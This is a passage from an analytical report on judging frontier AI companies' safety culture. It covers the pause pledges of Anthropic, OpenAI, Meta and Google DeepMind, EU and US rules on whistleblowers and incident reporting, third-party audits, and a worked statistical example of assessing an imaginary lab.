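A related and more persuasive argument is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause, the people who run the tests are under pressure not to declare it. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's risk assessments were subject to pressures of this kind. Bonuses for low injury counts similarly create pressure not to report injuries. Having an outside body make the judgement would reduce the pressure without abandoning the pledge, but Anthropic has argued that too few established organizations could do such work.

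Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation. But Karnofsky calls this "not a very recent update" and says the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Williams and Freund add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong rules than it appears to be.

Readers disagree about how to judge version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

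The new policy also contains promises that are easier to check than the old pledge. Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year it will hire outsiders to review whether it followed its own procedures. Its two remaining promises to delay, both for highly capable models, are much harder to check, and Anthropic itself would judge whether their conditions are met. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In a close race it might never apply. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs, but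 a single careless competitor would rule out this promise.

A company can also be more careful than its policy requires. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment. Yet when Anthropic found in the first half of 2026 that its Mythos model could discover and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, it restricted access to the model. A researcher who compared Anthropic's conduct only with its written promises would give it no credit for this.

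By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. It publishes a list of changes and keeps most old versions online, but an assessor still has to find the version that applied on the day of each decision.

### Pause pledges at the other companies

If a model reaches the "critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that this sentence drew criticism.

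The pledge to halt had its first real test in August 2026, with the Astra model. OpenAI said that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is less than a halt. However, its evidence that Astra had reached the critical level was still preliminary, and the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified its safeguards. Outsiders do not know when it did that, so it is fairest to say that OpenAI partly kept the pledge. That month OpenAI also began writing new rules, just as the old ones had begun to restrict its work. It called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

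Meta's framework once stated that if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In December 2025, METR listed Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development. In July 2026, however, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its own. The companies may have changed their wording in between, or the two organizations may have read similar wording differently, which would suggest that these pledges are loosely drafted.

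Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive says he would support one too. The Future of Life Institute notes that in each case this support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the three companies has promised to pause first, and each is among the rivals whose behaviour the others cite, so no pause will happen if they all wait for one another.

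### The record so far

The table covers the main promises in this section. "Test" means what an outsider would need to see.

| Promise | Date made | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House signatories: protect model weights | 2023–24 | Evidence of security measures | Mostly unverifiable; 11 of 16 disclosed nothing that earned a point |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for a safety effort | 2023 | Computing power allocated | Broken while the team existed, according to insiders |
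| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for more dangerous models | September 2023 | Safeguards in place | Kept in May 2025, after a narrowing of the security standard |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | September 2023 | Published tests | Withdrawn in March 2025, perhaps after it fell due |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | A pause when needed | Rewritten in February 2026 |
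| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | May 2024 | Document online by February 2025 | Twelve of 20 had published by December 2025 |
| Several companies: safety reports with new models | 2023–25 | Dates of report and release | Mixed; some late, some missing |
| Four companies: no military use | Before 2024 | Current usage policy | Reversed between 2024 and 2026 |
| Anthropic: no use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance | By 2026 | Refusal of contracts without these limits | Kept at the cost of a contract; actual use hard to check |
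| OpenAI: halt development at the critical level | April 2025 | Work stops until safeguards are specified | Kept in part in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta: pause if risks are too high | By 2025 | A pause when needed | Weakened by July 2026, according to reviewers |

Companies were best at keeping promises to produce something they had the resources to finish, such as a published framework or a set of classifiers. They were worst at keeping promises that would have taken computing power or training time away from their main work. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest exception. The limits were narrow, the Pentagon was demanding an immediate answer, and the public would easily have noticed if Anthropic had given way.

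OpenAI put a precise number on its promise of computing power but did not keep it, because nobody outside the company could see the allocation. Public visibility was not enough either, since AI companies dropped their bans on military use where everyone could see. Making a particular person responsible for the promise seems to have helped with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, though that is a single case described by someone who worked on it.

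These patterns come from 11 promises, chosen because they were important or well known. Journalists pay more attention to broken promises than to kept ones, so a complete list might look better. It might also look worse, because a company that makes only vague promises can never be caught breaking one.

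## Assessment from inside: audits, regulators and combined evidence

Outsiders don't know how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, or whether Anthropic was already training its ASL-3 models when it withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 tests. Someone with access to the companies' records could probably answer both questions in a day. New rules in Europe and the United States give regulators and auditors some of that access, although most of these rules concern models and incidents rather than safety culture.

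### What the files can show

The most useful document is probably the release schedule, with its edit history. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 March, and on 20 February a test shows that the model can help users plan cyberattacks. The edit history records whether the lab then moved the release to April, cut the retest from two weeks to three days, or changed nothing. If the model comes out on 1 March, outsiders can't distinguish it from a model that passed every test.

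Decision records show who objected to a release, who overruled them and why. Some objections are wrong, so overruling one is not in itself a bad sign. If managers never overrule anyone, staff may be raising only the objections they expect to win.

An assessor with access to personnel files can also find out what happened to the objectors. Suppose 30 people objected to a release last year and three of them have since been promoted, compared with 20% of comparable colleagues. At that rate, we would expect six promotions among the 30, but chance alone would produce three or fewer about 12% of the time. This evidence is too weak to prove retaliation, but it would justify reading the 30 files.

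A lab's internal reporting log shows how many concerns came in, how long each person waited for an answer and what changed as a result. The outcomes are more informative than the total, which is ambiguous on its own. For example, forty reports that led to five changed decisions suggest a working channel.

Records have their own bias, because people write differently once they know an auditor will read the result. They may give bland reasons in the minutes and have the real argument by telephone. An assessor should therefore treat a missing record as a finding, especially if nobody can show who approved a release.

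### Europe's seven signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU's code of practice is the only one of the new rules that deals with culture directly. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

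In Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The measure gives seven example indicators, and the right-hand column of this table suggests how an assessor could test each one.

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | Ask staff which test result would stop a release |
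| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Read written objections and the replies |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Check testers' bonuses and who their managers are |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Get the full results, response rate and wording |
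| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | Trace a random sample of reports to their outcomes |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Look for the dated notices |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about serious risks on reasonable grounds | Compare their later pay and careers with colleagues' |

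These are good indicators, and several resemble items that predicted performance at nuclear plants. But they are only examples joined by "and/or", so a company could rely on the easy ones, such as sending an annual email about its whistleblower policy. The survey indicator has no minimum score or response rate, and companies may run the survey themselves.

Another part of the code may be more useful to an assessor, because it requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and give this information to the AI Office if it asks. They need not collect it in one place until then. Under the code, a company should also have at least one executive who is in charge of monitoring risk and does not run research or product development. An assessor could ask how often that executive had opposed a release and what happened next.

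In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting pointed to the limits of existing legal protection for whistleblowers. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for reports about AI, with an anonymous option. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

### Duties under California and New York law

California's SB-53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to stop them from making these reports. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes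 more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response, and share the reports and responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter. These duties create records that an assessor needs. For example, if the records showed that 20 people had reported concerns and none had received an update, it would be hard for the company to argue that it had listened.

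The protection is narrow. A product manager who sees a skipped test would have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law. SB-53 also doesn't protect people who take information to a journalist or an outside safety organization, the kind of disclosure alleged in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects current and former employees, as well as contractors, who report serious dangers to a supervisor or a public body.

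Incident deadlines also provide a small test of culture. An assessor can compare the date an engineer first noticed a problem with the date the company officially "discovered" it. If two weeks usually pass between them, either staff are slow to pass on bad news or someone is postponing the official discovery so that the deadline starts later. From 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an annual anonymous summary of employees' reports. It will combine reports from all companies, so it won't show which lab has a problem.

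### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers companies should have: internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

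The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
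| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

These promises are easier to check than most of those in the previous section, because four firm commitments by six companies give 24 yes-or-no outcomes within two months. But they are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

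The accord's audits are also limited in scope. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could do that by testing models, without asking any employee how the company decides to release them. The board committee may matter more for culture, because it could ask for every objection that managers overruled. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying only that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January.

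### How auditors would examine culture

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for examining the company as well as its models. They define an audit as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's claims and practices, with secure access to non-public information. In late 2025 they found that existing outside assessments focused on models and covered safety culture comparatively little.

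One proposal sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, a small team tests one system for a few weeks, reads the documents it receives and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. The team accepts most of what the company tells it. Such an audit could miss a large gap between the company's policies and what its staff actually do.

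Audits start to examine culture closely at the second level, which takes months. Auditors read release checklists, decision records and logs of the problems staff escalated to senior managers. They then interview people from safety, security, policy and product teams to compare how the company makes decisions with what its policy requires. Brundage and colleagues think such interviews might reveal "a culture of corner-cutting in specific areas", which would show the auditors where to look for technical faults.

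At the third level, auditors stay for years, watch managers make major decisions and can read internal messages about safety. At the fourth, which does not yet look feasible, several independent teams make unannounced inspections and try to rule out deliberate deception. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests examining culture in depth once or twice a year, because culture tends to change slowly, with extra reviews after releases and incidents.

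One sample conclusion for the second level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", where a gate is a set of conditions a model must meet. That would be useful to know, but a lab could loosen its gate the week before and still follow it. Auditors would also need the gate's edit history and the names of the people who asked for the changes.

Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a second-level audit very roughly at $1 million or more. Anthropic's revenue for April to June 2026 came to about that much every 11 minutes, so money is not the obstacle. Qualified auditors are scarcer, and six companies have just agreed to hire them in the same month. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that might do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the proposal's adoption. The proposal also includes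 a candid account of how audits have failed elsewhere.

### Paid auditors, coached staff and target scores

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals their auditors failed to prevent, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the accord, for equal fees, would get 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits.

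The proposal therefore recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between auditor and lab, and that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at the higher levels. For audits of culture, who chooses the auditor matters just as much. A lab that can pick from five firms may pick the one least likely to ask about overruled objections, even if every firm is honest. A regulator or an industry fund could assign auditors instead.

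Companies can also prepare staff for interviews. Some preparation is harmless, such as explaining what the audit is for, but it becomes a problem if managers choose the interviewees, supply the phrases or send a lawyer to sit in. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 people know about a suppressed test result and managers choose whom the auditor meets, the auditor may meet none of the 50. Twenty interviewees drawn at random would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and 60 would have about a 96% chance. If coaching has persuaded half of the 50 to keep quiet, 60 random interviews would still have about a 79% chance of reaching someone willing to talk. Rehearsed answers are easier to spot if the interviewer asks for a specific occasion and then checks it against the schedule.

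Survey scores have a different weakness when people treat them as pass marks, because a lab can raise its score without improving its safety culture. The Future of Life Institute's threshold, for example, is 70% of staff saying they can raise safety concerns without fear. If 640 of a lab's 1,000 staff would say so, the lab scores 64%. Leaving out 100 contract testers, only ten of whom feel safe, raises the score to 630 out of 900, or 70%, although nobody has lied and nothing has changed for the testers. The lab could also raise its score by running the survey the week after bonuses, or by letting managers mention that a poor result might delay the next model.

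Regulators can reduce the temptation by having an outside body decide who is surveyed, when, and which questions change from year to year. They should also avoid attaching a penalty to the score. A low score is a good reason to inspect a lab, but if it also led to a fine, staff who own shares would have another reason to answer favourably.

### Four sources on one imaginary lab

Nuclear assessors already combine surveys with interviews, documents and observation. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how something similar could work at an AI lab of 1,000 people, using records from the past year.

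The assessor starts with an anonymous survey run by an outside body. Of the 600 people who reply, 504 (84%) agree that they can raise safety concerns without harm to themselves. The other 400 staff do not reply, so the share for the whole lab could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The survey also includes questions about events, and the answers make this result less reassuring. Among the 100 respondents who raised a concern last year, only 50 feel safe doing so. Among the 500 who raised none, 454 do, so most of the positive answers come from people who had not raised a concern that year.

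The next source is a random sample of decisions in which safety and the schedule conflicted. The assessor should compile the list of these decisions, because the lab's managers might leave out embarrassing cases. The assessor searches test logs, project schedules and the reporting channel for every late or bad test result that threatened a planned date, finds 120, and draws 40 at random.

| What the lab did | Cases out of 40 |
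|---|---|
| Moved the release date | 0 |
| Released on time, but restricted access or added a safeguard | 8 |
| Released on time after shortening the test or accepting the result | 26 |
| No record of who decided | 6 |

The random sample of 40 cases supports a fairly strong conclusion that delays were rare, if they happened at all. If the lab had moved the date in eight or more of the 120 cases, the sample would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all of them.

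The third source is people who have left. The assessor gets the names of all 120 leavers from the payroll and draws 40, so that the lab can't steer the choice. The lab releases them in writing from any confidentiality agreement for the interview, and 30 agree to talk. Together they describe 12 separate conflicts between testing and the schedule, nine of which are on the assessor's list of 120.

This overlap gives a rough idea of how many conflicts the list has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing what share of a second catch carries the mark. If the list has 120 conflicts and includes nine of the 12 that leavers recall, the true total is about 120 ÷ 0.75 = 160. With only 12 cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 127 to 280. Leavers may also remember mainly the dramatic conflicts, which are the most likely to leave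 a written trace, and in that case the list is missing more than this estimate suggests.

Finally, the assessor reviews a register of the lab's 20 public promises. Outsiders had classed eight as kept, one as broken, three as rewritten before they fell due and eight as unverifiable. Using computing and staffing records, the assessor finds that the lab kept two of the unverifiable promises and broke four, while two remain unclear. An outsider who left out the unverifiable promises would have reported that the lab kept 8 of 12 (67%), whereas the assessor counts 10 of all 20 as kept (50%).

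### When the sources disagree

In the survey, 84% of respondents feel free to object, but in the decision sample of 40 cases, no objection or bad test result delayed a release. Both findings can be true, because managers may be happy to hear objections that never delay a release. Averaging the two into a middling grade would therefore be a mistake.

The lab will probably reply that none of the problems was serious enough to justify a delay. It could be right, and the assessor can test this by asking outside experts whether they would have delayed the release in each of the 26 cases where the lab shortened a test or accepted a result. The experts would see what the lab knew at the time, but not what it decided or what happened later. The lab's record is reasonable if they would have delayed one release, but not if they would have delayed ten.

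A more charitable explanation is that the lab plans so cautiously that it seldom needs to move a date. The first version of each schedule would show whether it does. If managers had allowed six weeks for a test that normally takes three, the lab gave up the time at the planning stage, which the sample doesn't count. In this example, the 26 shortened tests and accepted results make that explanation unlikely, though not impossible.

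Objections may also get lost before they reach anyone with the power to act. The assessor can check how many of the concerns that staff raised through the reporting channel appear in the papers for a release meeting. If team leaders filtered most of them out, the executives may be telling the truth when they say that nobody objected. The remedy would then be a direct route from testers to the release meeting, but this would not help if the executives had seen the objections and overruled them all.

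Unless one of these checks clears the lab, the assessor should trust the decisions over the survey on what happens under pressure, because the decisions are direct evidence of it, while the survey measures how people feel about speaking up. A high survey score might favour "careful" by 1.5 to 1, and forty conflicts without a delay might favour "careless" by 10 to 1. Together, these likelihood ratios would lower a 50% belief that the lab is careful to 13%. The assessor could briefly report to the board that most staff say they can speak up, that those who have tried are much less sure, and that the lab kept to its schedule in every conflict.

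The results could also be reversed, with only 45% of respondents feeling safe raising concerns but the lab having moved the date in 12 of the 40 cases. The lab would then be behaving better than its staff believe. Perhaps managers never explain why a release slipped, so people assume the cause was a bug or a shortage of chips. Perhaps the lab has improved recently and its reputation has not caught up, which the dates of the 12 delays would show. Or one stubborn head of safety may have forced all 12 delays while everyone else kept quiet. In that case, the board should know that the lab's caution depends on her staying.

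Former and current staff may also disagree. If current staff report no skipped tests but former staff describe some, the former staff may hold a grudge, or the people who were bothered by the skipped tests may have left. When a former employee names a model and a month, the assessor can check the claim against the test log without having to judge anyone's character. After five such claims have checked out, it is sensible to give more weight to a sixth about something that left no record.

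A lab can keep its promises and still make poor decisions, because companies choose what to promise. If a lab kept every promise to publish a document but shortened 26 tests, its kept promises show only that it publishes documents reliably. A lab that broke several promises but often delayed releases may have promised too much in public and behaved well in private. That lab would be safer than its register suggests, although outsiders would be right not to rely on its next promise.
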